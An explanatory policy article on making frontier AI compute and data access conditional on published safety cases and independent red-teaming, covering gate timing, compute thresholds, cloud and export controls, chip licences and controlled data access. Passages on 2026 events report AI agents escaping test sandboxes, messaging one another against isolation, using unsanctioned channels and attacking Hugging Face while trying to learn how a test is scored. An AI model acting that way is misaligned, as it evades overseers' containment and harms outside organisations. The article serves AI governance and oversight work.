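# Making access to compute and training data conditional on safety cases and independent red-teaming

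## What conditional release is and what it is meant to do

Conditional release is a proposed way to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A developer gets the computing power or data for its next step of training only after meeting stated safety conditions, and loses them if it stops meeting those conditions. In its full form, the rule has two conditions. First, the developer must publish a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Then testers from outside the company must try to find flaws in both the argument and the model.

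The proposal concerns frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines these as highly capable general-purpose models that could have dangerous capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The definition includes the word "could" because nobody can reliably predict which models will turn out to have such capabilities, so it covers models before anyone has shown them to be dangerous.

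### How a frontier model is made

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to a model: data, algorithms and compute. Skilled people combine these inputs. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, measured in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations.

Control over compute, data and algorithms is very uneven. A handful of firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits. Developers use the chips in their own data centres or rent time in someone else's. Much of the data comes from public websites, which no single party controls, and some comes from companies that pay people to label examples or grade a model's answers. Algorithms are contained in developers' code and known to their staff, but anyone can use them once they are published.

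Developers first decide how large a model will be, which data it will see and how often. In pretraining, the model processes a vast body of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. This gives it broad abilities and takes a great deal of compute. Developers then refine the model, mainly through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, people or software grade the attempts, and training shifts it towards whatever scored well. After that, the developer usually uses the model inside the company before selling access to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups its safeguards by these stages. It prescribes sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse at scale once the public has access.

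Harm can come well before that last stage. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped their test environments in 2026 and attacked other organisations. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives about weak security, and the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time.

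### What sets it apart from other rules

A gate is a point in building or using a model that a developer may not pass without permission. The permitting body, which could be a regulator, a public compute programme, a cloud company or a treaty body, decides whether to grant it. Suppose a developer wants to train a successor to its current model with ten times the compute. Under conditional release, the permitting body might release a tenth of the compute budget once it has accepted a safety case for that much training and read the outside testers' report. The next part of the budget, or tranche, would depend on what training with the first one showed. If the developer's security failed halfway through, the supply of compute would stop.

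Conditional release differs from the approval of a finished product, though people easily confuse the two. A medicines regulator lets a company sell a drug after proper testing, and Anderljung and colleagues describe a similar licence to deploy AI models, but they doubt it would be enough. A check at the point of sale misses models that thieves steal or insiders leak before deployment. It also misses models that developers use internally or try out on small groups, which makes it hard to say where development ends and deployment begins. Some models may never go on general sale, because the developer keeps them to produce other things of value.

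Transparency rules, by contrast, require a developer to disclose how it manages risk but let training continue in the meantime. One example of the resulting disclosures is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May in response to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The framework covers models that the company has deployed externally and, for some risks, internally. Outsiders can read it and object, but OpenAI's supply of chips does not depend on their approval.

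A general pause stops every developer, whatever evidence each can show, while conditional release lets those who meet the conditions continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks for laws that would slow it down. Conditional release could still become a general pause in practice, without anyone having voted for one, if no developer can make a convincing safety case for the next step. The scheme's designers would do well to say beforehand whether they accept that outcome.

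Fixed waiting periods also differ from conditional release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on improving later ones. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei proposes legislating a wait of 60 to 90 days. A wait allows time for testing, but unless it comes with a condition, it ends on the same day whatever the tests find.

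### Why compute is the point of control

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other inputs. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, so it is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse to hand them over. The supply chain passes through very few companies, and compute can be counted.

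The counting is simple enough to do by hand. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a run in total FLOP is:

number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds × share of the peak actually used

Running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full use, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ at a more realistic 40 percent. A cloud company that knows only how many chips it rented out, and for how long, can therefore calculate the maximum size of the run without seeing the developer's code.

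Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these advantages. Copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. Conditions on data can therefore work only where somebody still controls access to it.

The case for withholding compute also rests on timing. Anderljung and colleagues point out that fines and other penalties punish a breach after the fact, which does little good if the breach has already released a dangerous model. A regulator who controls the next allocation of compute can act before the model exists. Conditional release shifts the burden of proof as well, because the developer has to produce evidence to get the compute it wants, whereas a regulator relying on penalties has to discover what went wrong inside a company that knows far more than it does.

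Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this argument. Better algorithms and chips keep lowering the cost of a given capability, so a fixed amount of compute achieves more each year. Some narrow models could be dangerous with very little compute. Controls also threaten privacy and commercial secrets, can concentrate power in whoever runs them, and give developers a motive to evade them. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and using such controls only for risks that justify acting in advance. They do not agree among themselves on which mechanisms are desirable.

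A harder problem is that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and before a training run there is no model to test. A safety case written at that point can describe the developer's security, the sandbox, the monitoring and the previous model's behaviour, but it can only offer a forecast of the new model's abilities. This seems the best reason to release compute in tranches, because testers can check the forecast against the model produced by each stage of training before the next stage begins.

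### The two conditions

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an orderly, defensible argument that the risks of deploying a system in a particular setting are acceptable. The argument starts from a claim, for instance that a model in training cannot reach the open internet. Narrower claims support it, such as that the sandbox has no outside connection, that the alarms work, and that somebody answers them at night. Each of these needs evidence, such as a log of failed break-out attempts. This structure is useful because a critic can check the argument link by link. A low score on a test of hacking skill proves little alone, because the model may have had the skill and not used it, so a safety case has to explain why the test would have detected it. Under conditional release, the case must cover a step of training, which is a less familiar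 subject for a safety case than a finished reactor or aircraft.

Red-teaming means testers deliberately trying to make a system or its safeguards fail. A red team might coax a model into giving instructions for a weapon, or try to get a harmful action past the software that monitors it. Here the team also attacks the written argument, looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim in the safety case might be false. This requires independent evaluators, meaning testers outside the developer whose pay, access and right to publish do not depend on a favourable result. Anderljung and colleagues expect outside scrutiny to make assessments more rigorous and developers more accountable to the public. But the evaluators' access is insecure as long as the developer grants it. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety staff, and a week later they wrote a letter, *OpenAI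 cannot make AI safe on its own*, arguing that the freedom to work with outside experts without fear is itself a safety mechanism. They have a stake in the dispute, but their point holds regardless of who is right about the dismissals.

### From licensing proposals to the developers' own calls

The idea goes back to the licensing proposals of 2023. Anderljung and colleagues, who included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out several ways to enforce safety standards, ranging from voluntary certification to fines to a government licence for deploying frontier models and perhaps for developing them. A development licence could require protection against theft, a register of risks and incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. They cited precedents for requiring permission this early. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special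 certificate before test flights, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and submit to inspection. They also thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified, and warned that hasty rules could lock in poor standards or entrench the largest companies.

That proposal required a check before training, but did not enforce it by withholding compute or ask for a public safety case. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues argued for using compute to enforce rules. That October, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged companies to produce and share safety cases, and governments to consider using them to assess compliance with future regulation. Companies had meanwhile begun to write their own rules for stopping development. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR,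 an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the policies of three developers all set conditions for halting development if safeguards proved insufficient. Under these policies, each developer judged whether its own safeguards were sufficient.

In 2026 the developers' own position changed. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company called full safety cases an aspiration and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

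On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and proposed limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up in capability. The news analysis *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the threshold or how to pass the check. It also reports that OpenAI wants a common rule because a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals.

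That motive makes the change of position easier to believe, but it does not show how strict a standard the companies would accept. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the best practice that Anthropic holds up for others to copy "woefully inadequate".

### What exists in December 2026

As far as the public record shows, no scheme in force combines an outside body that can withhold an input, a published safety case and independent red-teaming of that case. The parts exist separately. Governments withhold chips through export controls, but they decide by the buyer's country and require no safety case. According to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's September guidelines make training conditional on a written safety argument and leave the decision to senior staff, who each hold a veto. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators,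 outsiders who get access much like an employee's.

Audits have official backing in the United States, but not the force of law. In September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and Basu sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The White House is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Federal legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton expects that to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

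Developers have also delayed or paused their own work. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. The companies gave something up by doing this, and their decisions show that a frontier developer can stop. But each company decides for itself when to start again, and conditional release would take that decision away from it.

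Whoever sets out to build such a scheme has to settle a series of questions, roughly in this order:

1. At which points to withhold compute, and who should do the withholding.
2. Which conditions to attach to training data, given how easily it can be copied.
3. What a safety case must contain, and how much of it the public gets to read.
4. Who attacks the case and the model, with what access and on whose money.
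5. How to divide permission into stages, as nuclear regulators do.
6. How much checking to leave to the developer's own staff, a question on which aviation has had painful experience.
7. When to let a step go ahead on incomplete evidence, as medicines regulators sometimes must.
8. Which legal powers the permitting body needs to refuse or revoke permission, and how quickly it must decide.
9. How developers could get round the conditions, and what the conditions cost those who comply.

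## Choosing when compute is withheld and who withholds it

A permitting body can withhold compute at five points in a frontier model's development: when the developer buys chips, when pretraining starts, when reinforcement learning starts, at checkpoints during a run, and when the developer begins to use the model internally. An early check can prevent more harm than a late one, but there is less of a model to test. A scheme also needs a size threshold so that it does not cover every university project. Finally, it needs somebody who can cut off the compute in practice.

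### When to withhold

When a developer buys chips, the supplier can find out who the buyer is, where the chips will be installed and how well the site is guarded, but not which models the buyer will train. A developer uses the same chips for many models over several years and has not yet designed most of them at the time of sale. Conditions on the sale therefore have to concern the buyer: its security, its ownership and its willingness to admit inspectors. The supplier also has only one chance to withhold the chips. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that an exporter can neither take chips back nor control what the buyer does with them.

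The start of pretraining is the last point at which there are no new weights to steal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that developers should first have to notify the government of a planned frontier run, later submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually wait for approval, as they would for a rocket launch or certain high-risk biological experiments. The case would cover the capabilities the developer expects, its information security and its testing plans. Inspectors can check the security directly by visiting the data centre and trying to break in. By Belfield's account, no AI company in 2024 had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

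A pretraining gate would create little paperwork. Belfield expected regulation to focus on five to ten very large companies, each starting a frontier run once or twice a year. That is at most twenty applications a year, though each would be long and the regulator would need staff able to understand it.

By the start of reinforcement learning, testers have a pretrained model. They can measure what it knows about virology or software flaws, and give it a little extra training to see how easily dangerous skills emerge. They cannot yet observe how it will behave as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself with tools such as a command line, because it learns most of those habits during reinforcement learning. That is also when it starts to act on computers in earnest, running commands and fetching software.

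Events at OpenAI in mid-2026 show why that matters. In July, during a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated for METR, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the main model involved was an internal one. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

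A gate at public release would have come too late for all of this, and even a gate at internal use would have come too late for whatever happened in training. The inquiry was narrow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at one week in July, and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, though they describe those tools as often unreliable. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or verify its account of the earlier events in training. But it is clear enough that in July a model that had not gone on sale attacked an outside company.

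The attack also took place during a test of dangerous capabilities, the kind of test that is supposed to supply evidence for a gate. A permitting body that requires such tests therefore has to require good containment first, because a poorly contained test can cause the harm it was meant to measure.

Testers can gather evidence during a training run by examining checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved partway through. Training can either pause during the tests or continue. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips for five weeks and the tests take one week. If training pauses and the chips stand idle, the developer loses 16.8 million chip-hours, or about $34 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. If training continues, the model will have received another fifth of its total compute before anyone reads the results. Hold points that actually stop training are safer, but developers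 will press hard for few of them and for quick tests.

Once the model is ready for internal use, testers can examine nearly everything they would examine before a public release. A gate at this point can still prevent harms such as damage to the company's own systems or the use of an unsafe model to build its successor, but it comes too late to prevent the theft of weights during training. The start of internal use is also hard to identify, because a developer's staff try out a model long before anyone declares it finished. A workable definition might be the first time the model gets tools or credentials outside a sealed test environment.

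If a scheme could have only one gate, the start of reinforcement learning looks like the best place for it. By then there is a model to test, and most of the ways it could do harm by its own actions have yet to arise. But thieves could already have taken the pretrained weights and finished the training themselves, so it seems worth adding a lighter gate before pretraining, limited almost entirely to security and containment. Another gate before internal use also seems worth adding if the regulator can staff it.

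### How large a run has to be

Developers choose a model's size and the amount of its training data before they start, and a common rule of thumb turns those two numbers into compute:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and the training software needs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters, trained on 4 × 10¹³ tokens, therefore takes:

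6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If 100,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ per second. At that rate, a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations lasts 3 million seconds, or about 35 days. A permitting body can do this calculation from the developer's application and compare the result with the chip-hours that the data centre's operator reports.

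The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, and many newer large models use only some of theirs. If the model above used a tenth of its parameters at a time, its pretraining would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds to the total because the model has to generate each attempt before it can learn from it, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. A threshold that counted only pretraining would miss a developer who took a modest pretrained model and used most of the compute after pretraining.

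Two laws now set thresholds based on total training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies above 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used the higher figure, and Belfield described that figure in 2024 as the emerging standard. Belfield puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one. The 35-day run exceeds both. Developers who cross either threshold must assess and disclose risks, but neither law cuts off their supply of compute.

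A gate has to be triggered by a run's planned total compute. The example run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on its third day and 10²⁶ on its twenty-ninth, so a rule that applied only when the count reached 10²⁶ would take effect with less than a week of training left.

A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses a different kind of threshold. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies to data centres that give certain foreign-owned companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. At 16 bits, the threshold is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A cluster of that size running for a year at 40 percent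 of peak speed would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just short of the European threshold.

A limit on capacity is useful for conditional release because the data centre's operator can tell that it has been reached before any training begins. But it also catches customers who use a large cluster only to run models. A designer could use capacity to decide whom to question and total compute to decide who needs a permit. Customers could divide their work to stay under either kind of limit. The American rule deals with this by adding together "linked data centers" that share resources and work as a single whole.

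Compute is only a proxy for danger. Belfield accepts that regulating by capability would be more direct if capabilities were easier to predict. Belfield expects thresholds to rise so that they keep catching only a few systems, and cites projections that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could be possible by 2030. Efficiency gains, however, are a reason to lower thresholds. Since nobody can tell which effect will be stronger, it would be better for a statute to let the regulator revise the threshold on a fixed schedule than to set a permanent one. Egan and Heim likewise recommend that governments reassess the threshold periodically with industry.

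### Public computers

A government can most easily attach conditions to machines it pays for. In 2023, when Britain was planning a national AI Research Resource, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues proposed tiered access in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*. Users who wanted larger amounts of compute would have to demonstrate responsible use or submit their systems to outside review. Such conditions need little or no new law because they can go into the terms of use, and an administrator can end an allocation in minutes by closing an account.

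The problem is that the public machines are too small. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest in the British programme, has about 5,400 AI chips. Even with no other users, it would need about 21 months to complete the 35-day run at the speed assumed above. The United States offers researchers compute through its National AI Research Resource, and the European Union serves smaller companies and academics through AI Factories built around public supercomputers. California's transparency law set up a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. None of these four programmes appears to have adopted tiered safety review, and the companies that train frontier models do not depend on any of them.

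Public compute would still be a good place to practise. A programme could ask for a short safety case with its largest allocations, pay outsiders to attack it, and learn how long the process takes while the stakes are low, since a failure would delay a research group by only some weeks. The programme could also publish everything, which a company guarding a commercial model would resist.

### Cloud companies

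Most developers rent at least some of their chips, so cloud companies can measure their use of those chips and cut it off. Egan and Heim propose adapting the know-your-customer rules that require banks to establish who their customers are. A cloud company would verify the identity of any customer whose use exceeded a set amount of compute, keep records, watch for fraud, and report customers who matched high-risk profiles supplied by the government. The government could then require the company to refuse them service.

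Egan and Heim did not ask for a safety case, but a scheme like theirs could require one. The permitting body would issue the developer a permit for, say, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cloud company would check the permit before reserving the chips, meter the run, and stop it when the developer reached the permitted total or the permitting body withdrew permission. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives refusing compute to unlicensed customers as one example of enforcement that cloud companies could carry out.

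For now, the cloud company cannot judge the safety case itself, so someone else has to decide whether to withhold compute and the company has to carry out that decision. Heim and colleagues find that providers can probably tell a large training run from ordinary use of a model, and measure the compute it consumes, from information they mostly hold already. But providers cannot see which data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test without access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing might one day let a customer prove such facts without revealing the rest, but it needs more research.

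A provider can cut off compute very quickly, and Egan and Heim stress that it can restrict or end access at any stage. But providers have commercial reasons not to. The largest cloud companies invest in frontier developers or develop frontier models themselves, and a provider that stops a run loses revenue from one of its biggest customers. A legal duty, with a penalty for ignoring it, would have to outweigh these interests. Heim and colleagues also warn that developers could move to countries with laxer rules unless many governments adopt the scheme.

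US Executive Order 14110 called for cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models, but the order is no longer in force. Customer checks returned in November 2026 through export controls. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must now perform "robust due diligence" on who owns or controls their customers. These checks establish a customer's nationality and ownership, but not how safely it trains its models.

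### Export licences

Export control is the one area in which a government already releases chips only when the buyer meets written conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that licenses exports, set out a detailed example in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Since January 2026, it has considered exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse. To qualify, the exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

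- exports to China will not delay orders from American customers, and will not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States;
- the buyer checks its own customers and keeps out military and other prohibited users, including those who would connect remotely;
- a data centre that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to users whom the application did not disclose, unless the Bureau agrees;
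- an independent laboratory in the United States has reviewed every shipment.

The exporter must also describe the physical security of the site. Much of this could go into a safety rule with few changes, and the clause on laboratories is an especially useful template. The laboratory may not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain from the export except through its testing fee, and the Bureau can withdraw its approval of the laboratory at any time and for any reason. If that happens, the exporter loses the case-by-case route until it finds another qualified laboratory. But the laboratory tests only whether the chips perform as the application describes, and it may test just a sample of each batch. No condition concerns the behaviour of the models that the buyer will train.

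The November rule extends these controls to chips outside China that Chinese companies use over a network. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster notes that it covers changes of use after export, so a data centre that bought its chips legitimately can need a licence when it takes on a new customer.

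This partly addresses the problem that chips cannot be recalled. Data centres that already serve the affected companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, and those that continue without one risk losing future shipments. The threat works because data centres need new chips every few years, but it is slow, since a developer could complete the 35-day run twice within those 90 days.

Earlier American schemes offered advance approval in return for good security. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that in 2024 the government let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, provided that the host country gave assurances about safety and security. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that the data centres had to meet strict requirements first. A far broader rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have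 set licensing terms for chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced within months that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. An agency can quickly introduce and withdraw conditions that rest on its own rules, which matters to developers planning data centres and to anyone relying on the conditions for safety.

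Belfield wants to use access to chips as the reward for accepting safety oversight. A government would let a company accumulate a large cluster only if the company took part in the regulatory regime. A treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Belfield argues that the chip supply chain suits this arrangement even better than the nuclear supply chain does. Each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

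The incentive is strong as long as the chips are scarce and have no good substitute. Belfield concedes that much of the reason for the proposal would disappear if developers came to need less concentrated compute. China is building its own chip industry, and refusing to sell it chips gives it another reason to do so. The larger gap here is that export licences do not cover American developers training models in the United States.

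### Chips that run only under a licence

A chip could carry the condition with it. The idea is that an AI chip would work only while it held a valid licence, much as some software stops when a subscription lapses. The steps would be roughly these:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and stores in it the public half of a pair of cryptographic keys. The permitting body keeps the private half, without which nobody can sign a valid licence.
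2. When the permitting body approves a stage of training, it signs a small file that lists the chips and states an expiry date or a number of operations.
3. Each chip checks the signature and its own identity, and rejects any licence it has used before.
4. As the chip works, a protected counter inside it runs down.
5. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops, or slows to a speed useless for training, until a new licence arrives.

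The permitting body could halt a run by declining to sign the next licence, without access to the chips or a visit to the site. Limiting each licence to a set number of operations is safer than giving it an expiry date, because an owner may be able to set a clock back.

The length of the licence determines how quickly compute can be cut off. With weekly licences, a developer refused just after a renewal could still perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example run, a fifth of the total. Daily licences would reduce that to about 3.5 × 10²⁴, but then a fault in the licensing system lasting a day or two could stop data centres worldwide. Anyone who stole the private key could issue licences at will, and a government that held it could switch off customers for reasons unrelated to safety. Splitting the key, so that several institutions must sign together, would reduce both dangers, though signing would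 take longer.

Parts of this system already exist. Data-centre chips commonly check the manufacturer's signature on their built-in software when they start, and some recent ones can prove to a distant computer which software they are running. No manufacturer is known to sell an AI chip that needs an expiring safety licence. The hardest part is probably preventing physical tampering, because the chip would spend years in the hands of an owner with skilled engineers and a strong reason to defeat the counter. Chips already sold would mostly stay outside the system, so the licences would not cover most of the world's compute until those chips had been replaced over several years.

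The argument over a simpler feature, location verification, gives some idea of the politics. The proposed Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. This would help an inspector find a chip but would not stop it from working. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that staff of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The bill is one of three on chip security that senators may add to the annual defence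 bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee has backed a slate of chip-export measures for that bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), but none of this is law yet.

### Developers with their own data centres

Some frontier developers own their data centres, and others have exclusive arrangements with a company that does. In these cases no independent supplier can withhold compute, so the condition has to come from a law that forbids training above the threshold without a licence. Heim and colleagues argue that the rules should treat a company's supply of compute to itself like any other supply, so that a developer cannot avoid them by calling its use internal. The division that runs the data centre would then have to meter the research division's use and hold its permits.

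A company checking itself in this way needs outside verification. Belfield suggests regular reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, with inspections to follow later. One technique is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor would learn nothing about the content of the work. Inspectors could also compare the reports with what they found on site and check the chips for tampering.

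Compute is hard to cut off when the developer's own staff control the machines, because an order to stop takes effect only when they obey it, and the company can challenge the order in court. Withholding the next delivery of chips adds pressure but does not stop a run in progress. A licence could reduce the problem by requiring the developer to let an outside operator run the cluster, or to keep an inspector on site who can halt work. No government is known to license frontier training on either condition.

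A scheme to control frontier models has to start with a licensing law, even though this is the hardest option to enact, because it binds developers whether they own their chips or rent them. Cloud companies can then meter the compute that developers rent and cut it off. Export licences can extend the same conditions to buyers abroad, and they need the fewest new rules and institutions. On-chip licences would make it much faster to cut off compute under the licensing law, but a government that waited for them would let several generations of models be trained without any check.

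| Who or what withholds compute | Whom it reaches | How fast it can cut off | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute programme | Academics and smaller companies; hardly any frontier developers | Minutes, by closing an account | Programmes in the UK, US and EU, and one planned in California; apparently no tiered safety review |
| Cloud company with customer checks | Developers who rent chips | Minutes technically; longer if the contract or a court intervenes | US checks on customers' ownership under export rules; no safety permit |
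| Export licensing office | Foreign buyers, and foreign data centres with certain customers | At once for chips not yet shipped; 90 days for existing services under the November rule | Security, customer and testing conditions in force; none on model safety |
| Chip with an expiring licence | Every owner of a new chip, at home or abroad | When the current licence runs out | Some components; no known product; location checks pending in Congress |
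| Regulator licensing developers | All developers above the threshold, including those who own their chips | When the developer obeys, or a court compels it | Disclosure duties above 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California; no training licence |

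## Setting conditions on training data

A developer that loses access to a dataset can keep training on the copy it already has, whereas losing its supply of chips would force it to stop. At about four bytes a token, a copy of the 40 trillion tokens in the 35-day example run would take up 160 terabytes and fit on eight large hard drives.

Ending access to data also doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Developers have tried to remove particular knowledge from finished models, but *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) cites several studies in which a few hundred steps of further training restored it at negligible cost. Most pretraining text is public anyway.

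A permitting body therefore could not delay a general-purpose frontier model by withholding data. At most, it could keep certain abilities out of some models, or demand safety commitments from developers who badly want a particular dataset.

### Data that somebody still controls

Hospitals and research charities hold health and genomic records that have never been public. Government laboratories have unpublished experimental results, and publishers license their archives, usually for money and without safety terms. Conditions are most promising for biological data that does not exist yet, because a rule can apply before anyone copies it. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a report by the US National Academies, notes that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

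Controlled access is most developed for health records, where it is meant to protect patients' privacy. A permitting body could use much of the same system to enforce safety conditions instead.

### How controlled access works

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health records, genome sequences and body scans from 500,000 British volunteers. UK Biobank (2026) described its access system in detail in June, after a breach. A researcher goes through these steps:

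1. The researcher's institution shows that it has a record of genuine health research and is not in a country under sanctions. Staff also check each researcher's background.
2. The institution applies for a specific project. It states what data it wants and why the research is in the public interest.
3. A data access committee, the group that decides who may use the data, reviews the application with advice from ethicists.
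4. The institution signs a contract that lasts up to three years and is not negotiable. It may use the data only for the approved project, may not pass it on, and must delete any copies at the end.
5. Researchers analyse the data inside a secure enclave, a closed computing environment to which they bring their own code. UK Biobank's enclave is a cloud service called the Research Analysis Platform.
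6. Researchers take their results out. Ideally, somebody first checks that the files contain only results and no individual records.
7. The institution reports every year on its compliance, and UK Biobank compares the resulting publications with the project it approved.

Until 2026, UK Biobank had no check at step 6. Its platform stopped researchers from downloading the original files but let them download anything they had produced themselves. The campaign group medConfidential (2025) quoted a letter in which some of the platform's users warned that a malicious user "could trivially export data". UK Biobank was already buying an automated checking system, and estimated that checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

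### The breach of April 2026

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank's own monitoring had not detected this. Staff found three listings that appeared to offer participants' data, and used the coded identifiers in the sample data to trace them to approved projects. At one hospital, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. At another, a temporary employee had done the same. UK Biobank could not fully explain the third listing. It believes that nobody bought the data, but its account relies heavily on what the hospitals told it.

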